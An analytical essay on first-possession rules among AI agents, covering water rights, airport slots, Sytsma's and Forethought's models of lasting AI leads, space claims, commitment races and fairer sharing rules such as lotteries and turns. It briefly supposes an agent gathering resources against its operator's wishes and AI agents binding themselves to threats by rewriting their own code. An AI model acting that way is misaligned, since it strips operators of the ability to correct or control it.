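
The price of holding a claim had a stronger effect. People claimed far more than they could use while filing was cheap, and when the price rose in Ohio, the queue shrank within months. A higher price helps latecomers with real projects who are stuck behind speculators. It helps less against a rich early mover, because $750,000 in deposits is a small sum for a company building a data centre for several billion dollars but a large one for a start-up.

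Without resale, a resource tends to stay with whoever came first, as with the senior water rights that never moved. Resale lets latecomers in, but they have to pay an early holder. If early holders can outbid everyone else, as at O'Hare, resale leaves them with more than they started with. Frequent trading therefore doesn't show that early movers have lost their advantage, because they may have been paid for what they gave up.

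Early advantages faded most where somebody changed the rule or the supply. California accepted cuts when the Colorado River shrank and the federal government threatened larger ones, and small airlines entered New York and Washington after regulators made slots available to them. But the reformers usually began by protecting existing holders. When slot trading began, US airlines kept most of the slots they were already using, and the ITU reserved orbital positions for poorer countries in frequency bands that were still mostly empty.

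In all four cases, a legislature, court, regulator or treaty organisation backed the rule and could rewrite it, which limits what we can learn from them about AI agents. Agents on a single cloud platform are in a similar position, because the platform's operator can cancel reservations or change how it handles them. Agents that meet across platforms and countries may have no such authority over them. The closest case to theirs is the ITU, which cannot fine an operator or take down a satellite and relies on governments to follow its register. It is also the case in which latecomers won a share of the unclaimed frequencies but almost none of those already in use.

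## Whether an early lead in AI would become permanent

The case for permanent lock-in by early AI systems has four premises:

- Early systems can claim important resources before later systems exist.
- Later systems will respect those claims.
- Holding resources makes it easier to claim more.
- Nothing takes the holdings away.

The argument depends on all four, because a company can keep everything it claimed and still lose its lead. Suppose it holds 50 of the world's 100 large data centres and never gives one up. If the world builds 900 more and the company gets a tenth of them, its share falls from 50% to 14%.

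### What an early system can claim

A lead in AI usually means having the best model. A first-possession rule could not protect that lead as it could protect an agent's hold on a block of computing time, because a rival can overtake the leader without taking anything from it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that leaders held it for a median of about seven weeks. Open models, which anyone can download, trail the best ones by about four months.

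Chips, power contracts and building sites are different, because one company's use of them excludes another's. They also take years to match. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the US research institute RAND, estimates that a chip factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build and a data centre 1.25 to 5.5 years. Based on such figures, Sytsma assumes that a hardware gap between two economies would halve in roughly two to seven years if nothing sustained it. At the recent pace, the lead in model quality would pass from one company to another between 14 and 50 times in that period.

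Some parts of a hardware lead fade faster than others. Sytsma assumes that capital in general loses 7% to 12% of its value a year, but also tries 25%, because data-centre equipment may go out of date quickly. At 25%, chips are worth less than a third of their original value after four years. The site and its grid connection last much longer, so a first-possession rule would probably protect these best among an early mover's holdings.

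The cost of matching these holdings also limits how many companies can try. Worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure was running at about $410 billion a year in late 2025, according to figures that Sytsma cites. A newcomer that wanted a tenth of the new capacity would have to spend about $41 billion a year.

#### Whose lead it would be

Suppose a hospital's agent runs on one company's model and reserves a computing cluster that another company owns. If every other agent respects the reservation, the hospital gets its job done and the cluster's owner gets paid. The model's developer earns a fee, but it would earn the same fee if the job ran a day later. If the hospital later switches to a rival developer's model, it keeps the reservation.

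A first-possession rule among AI agents helps a developer mainly when the developer itself holds the resources, such as data centres and power contracts. Otherwise, most of the benefit goes to its customers and to the owners of the hardware. If an agent gathered resources for its own purposes against its operator's wishes, the lead would belong to the agent.

### Whether anyone would respect the claims

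Even if every agent followed the first-possession rule, a developer could still lose chips it had claimed first. The cloud operator might cancel the reservation, a court might void the contract, or a government might block the delivery. Under US export controls on AI chips, a Chinese company could be first to order a batch and never receive it. The rule protects a developer's claim only if courts, governments and rival companies also honour it.

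As a lead grows, Grafen's desperado effect makes rivals readier to fight, but the leader also becomes harder to beat. Suppose the disputed resource is worth 2 to a rival, and the rival loses all its future business if it fights and fails. These invented numbers show how its choice could change as the gap widens:

| Gap between leader and rival | Rival's future business if it yields | Chance of winning it needs | Chance of winning it has | What it does |
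|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4 | 67% | 50% | Yields |
| Medium | 1 | 33% | 40% | Fights |
| Very large | 0.5 | 20% | 10% | Yields |

In this example the rival is most dangerous in the middle, when it has little left to lose but could still win. An early mover would have to get through that period before its claims were safe. By then its rivals would be yielding to its strength, so it would no longer need the convention.

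### When holdings lead to more holdings

Sytsma's main concern is the premise that holding resources makes it easier to get more. The report distinguishes a first-mover advantage, which lasts for a limited time, from a decisive economic advantage, which sets off feedback that widens the lead until the follower can't restore the balance in time to matter. The size of the initial lead doesn't determine which kind it is, because a large lead can fade and a small one can grow.

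The model follows two economies, a leader and a follower, after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any work people can do. It tracks the leader's advantage in AI quality, in how widely its economy uses AI, and in hardware. Each gap tends to close as the follower copies, adopts and builds. But a lead in one area can widen the others. Using AI more widely provides experience that improves it, better AI is worth using more widely, and higher income pays for more hardware.

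If hardware is plentiful and the quality of AI doesn't directly speed up its own improvement, the lead grows when

β × ρ > a × b

Here β measures how strongly wider use improves AI, and ρ measures how strongly better AI leads to wider use, while a and b are the yearly rates at which the gaps in quality and use would close without these effects. Suppose a and b are both 0.2, and the leader starts with twice the follower's quality and use. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the twofold lead shrinks to about 1.4-fold in seven years. If they are both 0.3, it grows to about fourfold in the same time. As in the small model of role persistence, the outcome depends on whether having the resource helps the holder stay ahead.

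A shortage of chips or electricity helps the follower at first, because it stops the leader from using its better AI everywhere. But the leader can spend its higher income on more hardware, and if it does so fast enough, the shortage holds back only the follower, which cannot afford to do the same.

#### How often the simulated lead became decisive

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with values drawn at random from wide ranges and head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. Whatever the length of the head start, the lead was the kind that fades in 20% to 24% of runs. In the rest it was the kind that grows, though sometimes slowly. The leader became at least 100 times richer than the follower in 39% to 46% of runs with a three-month head start, and in 58% to 62% with a two-year one. At a 100-fold gap, a leader that invests a tenth of its income in hardware spends as much on it in one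 year as the follower earns in ten.

These percentages depend heavily on the range Sytsma chose for one parameter, which sets how the gap in AI quality affects its own growth. Sytsma drew its value uniformly from between −0.30 and 0.50. A positive value represents an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement, and any positive value makes the lead grow in the model. Five eighths of the range is positive, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs had to diverge regardless of the other parameters.

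Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, only 82 did so without an intelligence explosion, and in 80 of those the cause was income reinvested in hardware. About 5% of the roughly 1,500 runs without an intelligence explosion reached that gap, compared with nearly 80% of the runs with one. More than half of the runs without an explosion were of the kind in which the lead fades.

The simulations therefore give little reason to expect permanent dominance from an early lead alone, but good reason to expect it if AI greatly accelerates AI research and the leader keeps the benefits. Sytsma set the top of the range by assuming that automation makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for the quality of AI, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. Nobody has measured how much of the speed-up would stay with the leader. If rivals could copy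 nearly everything, the result could be negative even with automated research.

The model also assumes that everyone respects existing claims. The leader keeps its factories because nobody steals, invades or expropriates. Its lead grows through investment, so it doesn't need to win disputes over new claims. If agents replaced the first-possession rule with a lottery for each night's computing time, the change would hardly affect an economy that grows this way.

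#### Economies that grow faster as they get bigger

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), the research organisation Forethought expects AGI to let an economy turn output into more labour by building more machines that do the work. Growth could then speed up as the economy got larger.

Forethought uses an illustrative equation in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. If one economy starts at twice the size of another and they initially grow at 2% and 1% a year, the larger is three times the size of the smaller after 25 years, six times after 40 and eleven times after 45. The equation can't hold for long, because it gives the larger economy infinite output after 50 years, but it shows how a lead could widen without anyone seizing anything.

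Trade weakens the argument. Countries that trade extensively grow more as a single economy would, so if the United States has 25% of world output, the countries producing the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest on its own. Forethought thinks a lead in AI could plausibly take the United States past half, and notes that the United States and its allies together already produce more than that.

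A coalition that excluded the rest might not stay together. If 51 of 100 equal parties left the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25. Parties that foresaw this might refuse to take part. Forethought thinks a shared ideology or a single government could prevent such splits.

An AI developer would find it harder than a country to turn a lead into a large share of world output, because it has to pay for its chips and electricity, compete for customers and obey a government. Forethought judges it less likely that a single company could outgrow the world than that a country could, but still "strikingly plausible".

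### What could take the lead away

Forethought finds copying the most convincing reason an early lead might not last. Latecomers can adopt technology without paying to discover it, as Japan and China did when they grew faster than the United States. Blocking this would be expensive for the leader, because its own companies want to sell abroad.

Forethought also expects much of the new machinery to appear outside the leading country, because most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are there. AI from the United States might show German workers how to build robots in local factories, and those robots would then build the next generation in Germany. Forethought concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

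A comment on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that copying would become much harder during a fast intelligence explosion. If AI systems did all the research, no human employee would know the secrets, and a human spy could not join the team. On this view, even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow all other countries unless they attacked it or imposed a severe embargo. The four-month lag of open models is weak evidence about that situation, since it comes from a period when people still did much of the research and moved between companies.

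Governments can also intervene to hold back the leader. Sytsma tested this on the runs that ended in a 100-fold gap, with the government acting once the leader was five times richer than the follower. The strongest kind of policy used controls on advanced chips and limits on building new capacity to slow both the leader's research and its use of AI. At medium strength, this prevented the 100-fold gap in about 68% of cases without an intelligence explosion, but only 6% with one. Restricting the leader's access to foreign markets did much less. Acting earlier usually worked better, although without an intelligence explosion, the strongest controls worked about as well when applied somewhat later.

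Sytsma does not claim that a decisive advantage would be permanent. The simulations leave out alliances and changes in institutions, which reduced several of the early leads in water and airport slots.

### First claims beyond Earth

The assumption that early movers would keep their holdings is more plausible in space. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes an industrial explosion in which robots and factories build more robots and factories without human labour. This growth could continue until natural resources ran short. Whoever had already claimed those resources would then decide who could keep growing.

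Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the boldest case that a small head start in collecting the rest could be decisive. In its scenario, a company or country sends solar panels to an asteroid, uses their power to mine it, and makes more panels from the material. The panels would eventually form a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun.

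According to the essay, the area of panels would grow about 80-fold in four years. If the first mover had spent $500 million, a rival that started four years later would need to spend $40 billion to catch up. Close to completion, the first mover could have five times as much energy as its rival and might use it to destroy the rival's swarm.

One commenter on the essay considers machines that double in number every month, which would put a first mover with a one-year head start about 4,000 times ahead. The commenter agrees that such a gap would be decisive but thinks it would not arise, because every country with the technology would know this and start at once. Another commenter doubts that anybody could prepare in secret, since today's research on space mining is as far from a self-copying factory as a medieval blacksmith is from a modern battery plant. The essay gives only a 20% chance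 that someone could hide the work, and not for long.

Forethought's reply concerns how resources in space would be divided. If a country with 60% of world output could take 90% of the solar system, its moderate lead would become overwhelming. If it could take only about 60%, it would keep the share it already had, so space claims could lock in dominance but would not create it.

Here a first-possession rule might make more difference than it does for chips. The essay points out that a swarm built closer to the Sun would shade an older one, so a latecomer with better, more heat-resistant panels could win. If everyone respected the first swarm's claim to its sunlight, the latecomer would have to stay behind it. The rule's effect would also depend heavily on how far a claim reached, as in Hume's example of the small island and the large one. A probe that lands on one asteroid might claim only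 that asteroid, or every asteroid its copies could reach within ten years.

An early mover could also try to enforce its claim by keeping others on Earth. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* considers an actor that fills low orbits with debris so that rivals can't launch safely. Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?* finds this less worrying than it first appears, since stronger shielding would get rockets through with a manageable increase in weight. It does not rule out better ways of blocking launches.

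Space law gives early movers some freedom to take resources. The Outer Space Treaty stops countries from claiming territory, but the essay on Dyson swarms notes that US law and the Artemis Accords, a set of space exploration principles drawn up by the United States and its partners, permit asteroid mining. Companies might not need formal title to the sites they mine. Bennett School (2026), a public policy institute at Cambridge, warns that private decisions about safety zones on the Moon could soon look like acts of government. The Belfer Center at Harvard describes the Moon's south pole, which probably has water ice, as a focus of US–China competition. A safety zone around the best ice there would work much like a first claim.

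### Committing before understanding

If a resource goes to whoever claims it first, everyone has a reason to hurry. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or faster, by putting less effort into reducing risks. When the gain from being first exceeds the risk they see in going faster, both are likely to accelerate. They can get stuck racing because neither wants to slow down alone, even if both would prefer to slow down together.

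How careful developers choose to be depends largely on how much they would gain by winning. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) represents the advantage of winning as a number from 0, where the winner gains no advantage, to 1, where the winner takes everything. A first-possession rule that developers expected to last would raise their estimate of this number. Expecting lock-in could therefore make them less careful even if it never happened.

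*The Commitment Races problem*, an essay on an online forum, describes a version of this race in which agents that choose purely by expected consequences compete to make commitments. Such an agent gives in to threats it believes, and makes threats when it expects the other side to give in. Each agent therefore wants to commit first, like Schelling's driver without a steering wheel. An agent moves first if the other learns of its commitment before making its own, regardless of which one commits earlier in time.

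In the Hawk-Dove game, an agent that commits to fighting wins the resource if the other agent learns of the commitment in time. If both commit before learning of each other's commitment, they fight, and if their commitments are permanent, they can fight repeatedly.

Taking more time to think would produce better commitments, but it would also give the other side time to commit. The essay gives the example of two AGIs that each decide early on to punish anyone who bullies them, but define bullying by different standards of fairness. Suppose they later have to divide 100 hours of computing time, of which agent A could use all and agent B at most 50. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two gains, gives each agent 50 hours. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could hope for, about 67 hours for A and 33 for B. If A has committed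 to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, they demand 117 hours between them, so each sees the other as a bully and they fight.

A first-possession rule would avoid this argument, because the agents could check who already had the hours. They could still commit to different definitions of possession, for instance about whether an unpaid reservation counts, and discover the difference only when neither could back down.

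One objection is that ruinous threats are fairly rare among people. The essay argues that software could bind itself far more firmly than a person can, by changing its own code, and could more easily prove that it had done so. Concern for reputation might also restrain it less. The essay describes its claims as weakly held and leaves open whether the problem is a big one.

The problem is smaller while people can change what agents do. A developer can retrain its agent, and an operator can shut it down, so a rival has little reason to believe the agent will fight forever. But a developer could commit its agents to fighting by publishing a rule for all of them and refusing to revise it. It would gain most by doing this early, before it knew much about the disputes its agents would face.

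## Fairer rules for contested resources and how agents could adopt them

A developer that can bind its agents to fight for whatever they hold could also bind them to a rule for sharing. In any single contest, such a rule works for the same reason as first possession. Suppose two agents see a coin toss that decides who gets tonight's block of computing time, and each expects the winner to refuse to yield. The loser earns 0 by yielding and −1 by fighting, so it yields, even if it had the block yesterday. The rules differ in who gets the resource over many contests and in what the agents need to make them work.

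### Ten contests under five rules

Agents A and B want the same block on ten consecutive nights. The block is worth 2 a night, and the loser of a fight suffers damage of 4. A arrives first, and both agents always follow the rule in force.

| Rule | A expects | B expects | How the ten nights can end | Average number of handovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First possession | 20 | 0 | Always 20 and 0 | 0 |
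| One fair lottery at the start, and the winner keeps the block | 10 | 10 | 20 and 0, either way round | 0 |
| A fair lottery every night | 10 | 10 | Usually close to 10 each (standard deviation about 3.2) | 4.5 |
| Turns on alternate nights | 10 | 10 | Always 10 each | 9 |
| Possession expires after five nights, and a fair lottery decides who gets the other five | 15 | 5 | 20 and 0, or 10 each | 0.5 |

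Nobody fights, so every rule divides the same 20. A rule can be fair in its chances, giving both agents the same expected amount, without being fair in its results. The single lottery gives A and B equal chances, but the winner gets everything and the loser is left in the same position as an agent that arrived second.

Over ten nights, the nightly lottery gives each agent exactly five only about a quarter of the time, and in about one run in nine, one of them wins eight or more. The split becomes more even with repetition. The standard deviation of A's share of the nights is 16 percentage points over 10 nights, 5 over 100 and 1.6 over 1,000. Agents that contest a block every minute reach 1,000 contests in 17 hours. The best site for a data centre may come free only once in thirty years, so a lottery for it would be repeated too rarely to even out.

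Expiry limits how much a head start is worth. Suppose each night's use is worth 2, A's first possession lasts L nights, and fair lotteries settle the rest. Over n nights, A expects n + L and B expects n − L. With L = 5, that is 15 and 5 over ten nights but 105 and 95 over a hundred. A's advantage over an even split stays at L however long the contests go on. This requires a lottery after the expiry. If the agents race for the free block instead, the faster one wins it back each time.

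Rules that give everyone another chance should also be more stable. An agent that loses the nightly lottery on the third night still expects 7 from the remaining nights, which it would lose if the cluster's operator expelled it for fighting. The loser of the single lottery expects nothing more, so, like Grafen's desperado, it has little reason not to fight.

### What the rules need

A lottery needs a random number that neither side can influence, and two agents, A and B, can produce one without a referee. Each secretly picks 0 or 1, adds a long random string, and sends the other a scrambled version that hides the pick but lets the other check it later. Then both reveal their picks and strings. A gets the block if the picks match, and B gets it if they differ. If either agent picks at random, the other can't improve its chances. But the agent that reveals second can see that it has lost before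 it reveals, so the rule must treat failing to reveal as losing.

The harder requirement is that agents cannot create extra identities for themselves. If B enters nine copies of itself against A's single entry, B wins nine lotteries out of ten on average, and it would get the same share of turns under a rotation. First possession is less vulnerable once a resource has a holder, because challengers yield no matter how many there are.

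Charging for lottery tickets would leave the agents no better off than having no rule. Suppose each agent can buy as many tickets as it likes, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Both then do best to spend 0.5 a night, which leaves each with an average of 0.5. They would earn the same average with no rule, fighting a quarter of the time. With tickets, the operator collects what they would have lost by fighting.

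Taking turns also requires agents to remember past turns. Two agents that meet every night only have to remember who went last, but an agent that meets strangers can't know whose turn it is. A public log would solve this, because agents could give each block to whichever one had won fewer blocks recently. But it would also reward agents for opening a new account after every win, since an account with no history would always seem to be next in line.

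#### Handovers and lost investment

Suppose each handover reduces the total value by 0.5, because the new holder has to copy its data onto the cluster. Over ten nights, nightly turns waste 4.5 of the 20, and a nightly lottery wastes 2.25 on average. Two turns of five nights each waste only 0.5 and still give each agent ten before that loss. However, B has to trust A to leave on the sixth night, when A has already had its whole share and gains nothing by keeping its word. Shorter turns put less at stake at each handover.

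Agents also invest less in something they may lose. Suppose A can spend 4 at the start to adapt its software to the cluster, which makes each night it holds the block worth 0.5 more. Under first possession it would earn 5 from this, so it invests. It would earn 3.75 on average under the five-night expiry and only 2.5 under turns or a nightly lottery, so it wouldn't invest under any of those rules. The rules could make a new holder pay for improvements it takes over. If B wins the block after five nights and pays A 2.5 for the remaining value of the work, A gets 5 whether or not it keeps the block. That works only if B can use the improvement and the two agree on its price.

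#### Auctions

An auction needs money but not memory. It doesn't need unique identities either, because nine copies of an agent have no more to spend than one. If both agents value the block at 2, an ordinary auction drives the price up to 2, so A and B gain nothing and the seller takes the whole 20. If the winner pays the loser instead, bidding stops at 1, because winning is then worth 2 − 1 and losing is worth 1, and each agent ends up with 10.

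Auctions do best when the agents' needs differ. If A's job is worth 3 tonight and B's is worth 1, an auction gives the block to A, while a lottery gives it to B half the time and loses 1 in value on average. But a high bid can also reflect what the bidder already has, as it did for the biggest airlines at Chicago O'Hare.

#### Compensation

The philosopher John Locke thought that people could come to own unowned things by working on them, at least where they left "enough, and as good" for others. Claiming a block that only one job can use violates this condition, known as Locke's proviso, because nothing as good remains tonight. The holder could still serve its purpose by paying those who go without.

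How much A should pay B depends on what B's outcome is compared with. The philosopher Robert Nozick read the proviso as requiring that others end up no worse off than if nobody had taken the thing. With no rule, B would earn 0.5 a night, so A would owe 5 over ten nights and keep 15, the same split A expects under the five-night expiry. Under an equal-share standard, A would owe 10.

The two standards give nearly the same result when fights are very damaging. With a cost of 40 instead of 4, agents without a rule rarely fight and each earns 0.95 a night, so Nozick's standard requires A to pay 9.5. A holder that wants to pay little could argue that agents would have fought often without a rule, and someone has to judge whether that is true.

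### The case for first possession

If a resource has to be found before it can be shared, the finder's share must be large enough to justify the search. Suppose a survey costs 6 and has an even chance of finding a site worth 20. If the finder keeps the whole site, the survey earns 10 on average and is worth doing. If the finder has to share the site equally, the survey earns only 5 on average and isn't worth doing. The finder needs more than 12 of the 20, so a rule that gave it 13 and the latecomers 7 would still make the survey worthwhile.

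First possession therefore justifies a reward for the first finder, but not necessarily a permanent or complete one. The reward can also be too large, since in Lueck's model equal rivals may spend the whole value of a resource on getting to it first. This justification hardly applies to a reservation for tonight's computing time, which no one has to discover.

The stronger argument for first possession among AI agents may be its simplicity. A challenger only has to check who holds the resource, with no need for a lottery, a payment, a record of turns or proof that the other side is one agent rather than several. Agents that meet once, across platforms with different operators, may lack those things. Within a single cloud platform, the operator already keeps a log and knows its customers, so the simpler rule helps much less.

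### Whether players find equal rules for themselves

When nobody yet holds a new resource, the rule for later rounds affects how hard everyone fights in the first. Bhaskar (1997), in *Breaking the Symmetry*, studied two initially identical players who meet twice. If exactly one gets its way in the first round, they can use that result to settle the second. Bhaskar calls the convention "bourgeois" if the winner takes the prize again and "egalitarian" if the other player takes it. If both fought or both yielded, they choose at random again.

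Applying this analysis to the Hawk-Dove game with V = 2 and C = 4 gives the following results:

| Rule for the second round | Chance that a player fights in the first round | Chance that both do | Each player's expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the first round | 50% | 25% | 1 |
| The first winner keeps the prize | 83% | 69% | 0.25 |
| The other player gets the prize | 17% | 3% | 1.58 |

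If the winner keeps the prize, winning the first round brings 4 instead of 2, so both players usually fight for it. They do worse than they would with no rule. If they swap, a player gets 2 in total whether it wins or loses the first round, and hardly anyone fights.

*Egalitarianism and efficiency in repeated symmetric games* (Bhaskar, 2000) gives the general result that when identical players use identical strategies, the most efficient stable patterns of play must also be egalitarian. This condition suits copies of one model better than agents from different developers, which need not behave alike. The result also applies only while nobody holds the resource, because a visible holder prevents an opening fight over it. It therefore gives no reason to prefer taking turns with a resource that already has a holder.

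Patient players who meet indefinitely must also settle on the same pattern of sharing, since many patterns divide the prize equally. Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers (2014), in *Symmetric play in repeated allocation games*, argue that people look for a simple pattern that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off. Their experiments support much of this theory.

#### People taking turns

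In the Sydney experiment, where players met a different opponent each round, one colour usually took the larger share. People who keep the same partner behave differently. Hawkins and Goldstone (2016), in *The Formation of Social Conventions in Real-Time Environments*, recruited 568 people online and paired them for 50 or 60 rounds. Each round had two targets, one worth 1 cent and the other worth either 2 or 4. Partners who went to different targets each got the money there, but if they went to the same one, neither got anything.

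Pairs could share the better target by alternating. They could also have one player always go to the top of the screen and the other to the bottom, which worked like a lottery because the software chose at random each round which position was worth more. Either way, both players earned about the same in the long run.

In half the conditions, players could watch each other move and change direction on the way. These pairs earned 84% of the money available, against about 70% for pairs who had to choose blindly. Hawkins and Goldstone also divided the number of times the less lucky player got the better target by the number of times the luckier player did. This ratio averaged 0.69 when players could see each other, or about 20 wins for the less lucky player to 29 for the luckier one. It was 0.51 when they chose blindly and the better target was worth 4 cents.

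Higher stakes made people settle on a rule. Among players who could see each other, pairs competing for 4 cents clashed more in the early rounds than pairs competing for 2 cents, but they clashed less after the first fifth of the game and had more regular patterns by the end. With little at stake, players could settle each round separately.

The losing player in this game still got a cent, unlike a challenger that goes without a block, and neither player held anything between rounds. Hawkins and Goldstone also doubt that taking turns would work among strangers, who can't remember whose turn it is.

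#### Learning agents with a shared signal

Software agents can learn to share if they have a common signal, even a meaningless one. *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning* (Cigler and Faltings, 2014) studies agents that compete for radio channels, where a transmission fails if two agents use the same channel at once. All the agents see the same number, such as a clock reading or the decimals of a share price, and each keeps a table of what to do for each possible value.

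At first, every agent plans to transmit for every value of the signal. After a collision, each agent involved has a fixed probability of giving up transmission for that value. An agent that has given up listens to a randomly chosen channel and takes it if it is free. The agents eventually settle on who transmits for each value, and the outcome becomes fairer as the number of possible values rises.

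With two agents and one channel, the procedure amounts to tossing a coin for each value of the signal. If the signal has only one value, one agent gets the channel permanently, as in a single lottery. With 100 equally common values, the standard deviation of each agent's share is 5 percentage points. But the agents have to settle each value separately. If each agent gives up half the time after a collision, they collide twice per value on average, or about 200 times for 100 values.

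Cigler and Faltings report that another team used the method in a real wireless network, with the transmitted data as the signal, and got two to three times the throughput of a scheme in which devices transmit at random. But Cigler and Faltings assume that agents are willing to cooperate. If using the channel is free, a "bully" can keep transmitting until everyone else does better by giving up. They propose charging for use, so that an agent gains no more by taking the resource than by yielding it.

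A shared signal doesn't guarantee fairness. The learning rule in *Learning Efficient Correlated Equilibria* (2015) uses one to keep agents close to the highest total payoff most of the time, but in the ten-night example, A's monopoly gives the same total payoff as taking turns. In *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (2021), the signal influenced learning agents' choices most when resources were scarce.

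#### Learning agents without one

Without a signal, learning agents can do worse than chance. Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (*The Coordination Gap*, 2026) had between 2 and 10 agents compete repeatedly for one prize. An agent that reached it alone got all of it. If several arrived together, each got a small share, and if all arrived together, none got anything. The agents used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of how much reward each action has brought and mostly picks the best one.

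Papadopoulos and colleagues scored how regularly agents took turns winning the prize, from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning perfect rotation. Two trained agents scored 0.32, while two agents acting at random scored 0.49. With five agents, the scores were 0.06 and 0.24, respectively. Ten trained agents rotated the prize about as well as if two of them had taken turns and the other eight had never won. The scores rose while the agents were still experimenting and fell as they settled into habits, so learning concentrated access.

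The usual fairness measures did not reveal this failure. With five agents, a measure that compares the lowest and highest total rewards stood at 0.96, close to a perfect 1. Such a measure ignores the order of wins, so it gives the same score whether agents take turns nightly or hold the prize for a year each. The versions that Papadopoulos and colleagues examined also leave out any agent that has won nothing, so an operator using them to check for lock-in would overlook the agents that were completely shut out.

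Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest several causes. An agent has trouble learning that losing now will lead to a win ten rounds later, and the other agents keep changing while it learns. A more complex learner that used a neural network did no better with three agents. The results do not show how language models would behave, since those models have already been trained on human writing about taking turns.

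#### Language models

Early models did not take turns despite their knowledge of turn-taking. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata and colleagues had models play the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players gain by choosing the same option but prefer different ones. People who play it repeatedly tend to alternate, but GPT-4 kept choosing its own preferred option, even against a partner programmed to alternate. In later work on the same experiments, GPT-4 coordinated better when it had to predict the other player's move before choosing its own.

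Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *FAIRGAME*, ran the same game for ten rounds with four models available in February 2025, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Results depended on the model, the language of the instructions and whether agents were told to be cooperative or selfish. Letting agents talk did not reliably help in *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), where Llama 4 agents often did slightly better without messages in English or Arabic, and GPT-4o improved over the rounds without them. Both studies concern whether players pick the same option, which two agents can do even if one of them gets its favourite every time.

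A contest over limited capacity is closer to the computing block problem. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) ran 43 games in which three or four agents repeatedly decided whether to request a resource that could serve only one or two of them. The agents could not communicate, but they saw how many had asked in recent rounds. Three agents that each requested a resource serving one agent with probability one third would overload it 26% of the time. Groups of smaller models overloaded their resource in 54% of rounds and groups of larger ones in 73%, although the runs also differed in other ways.

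Mori and Johnson attribute this to agents reasoning alike from the same history and reaching the same conclusion, so they all ask or all stay away. A larger model that reasons more consistently may make this worse. Mori and Johnson suggest letting the model do the reasoning and using a random number to make the final choice. A lottery that all agents can see could avoid overloads completely by picking exactly one agent every night.

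The larger models tested included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer versions have since replaced both, so today's models may take turns more readily. A developer that wants its agents to share can give them a lottery to use without first finding out whether this is true.

### How long the effects of one lottery lasted

Researchers have not studied how the results of a lottery affect AI agents over several years, but Georgia's land lotteries show how they affected people. In 1832 the state gave away a large area by lot, and nearly every adult white man in Georgia took part. The Cherokee, who lived there, were excluded, and the US Army forced most of them out in 1838. The lottery was fair only among those the state allowed to enter, and it overrode the claims of the people already living on the land.

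*Up from Poverty?* (Hoyt Bleakley and Joseph Ferrie, 2013) traced the winners and losers and found that after 18 years the winners were richer on average, by about as much as the median man owned. Most of the difference came from more winners being rich and fewer being in the middle, and winning did little to reduce the number who were poor.

The advantage did not pass to the next generation. *Shocking Behavior* (2016), which follows the families for about fifty years, reports that winners had slightly more children but did not give them more schooling. Their sons were no wealthier or more literate than the losers' sons, and their grandchildren were no more likely to attend school. For AI developers, the 18-year result is probably the better guide, because winners' estates passed to several heirs, while a company can keep its holdings together indefinitely.

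The size of the lots had a more lasting effect than who won them. The state used different lot sizes in different areas. Bleakley and Ferrie found that farm sizes matched the original lots almost one for one for 50 to 80 years, and that the pattern disappeared only after about 150 years. They estimate that poorly sized lots lowered land values by about a fifth in the late nineteenth century. Designers of a lottery for AI resources would likewise have to choose its units carefully. If each prize is a whole data-centre site, small developers may be unable to use what they win, and the site may be hard to divide later.

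### Choosing a rule before anyone knows who will be first

Agents should find it easiest to agree on rules before any of them knows who will arrive first. The philosopher John Rawls used this idea when he asked which principles people would choose for their society without knowing their own place in it.

Not knowing who will be first doesn't by itself lead agents to choose an equal rule. An agent with an even chance of being first expects 10 under every rule in the table. If it cares only about the average, it will prefer first possession or a single lottery because they have no handovers.

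A cautious agent would not value these rules equally. Suppose it values its total by the square root, so going from 0 to 10 matters more to it than going from 10 to 20. Taking turns gives it a certain 10. A nightly lottery is worth the same to it as a certain 9.7, the five-night expiry 7.3, and first possession only 5. A start-up whose survival depends on one site is in this position, while a large company that contests thousands of blocks a day can judge the rules by their average results.

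Developers gradually lose the chance to agree on a fairer rule as they learn how they compare with their rivals. An agent that cares only about its average payoff prefers first possession to taking turns once it thinks its chance of being first is above 50%, and the cautious agent does so above 71%. Two rivals that are each 75% sure of being first would therefore both vote for first possession, though at least one of them is overconfident. The lead in model quality changes hands so often that few developers can be sure of having the best model next year, but they already know fairly well who will have the most chips.

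### Rules set by operators and standards bodies

A body that sets defaults can switch all agents to a new rule at once. A cloud operator could let each reservation expire after a week and draw lots for the next one, or a standards group could build a lottery into the agents' reservation protocol. Neither would need to punish anyone, because an agent that expects all the others to follow the published rule does best to follow it too. Latecomers also wouldn't need to recruit a committed minority to change the rule, which by the earlier estimate could take about a fifth of all agents.

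Even an optional lottery would matter, because agents that have the option can begin to use it among themselves.

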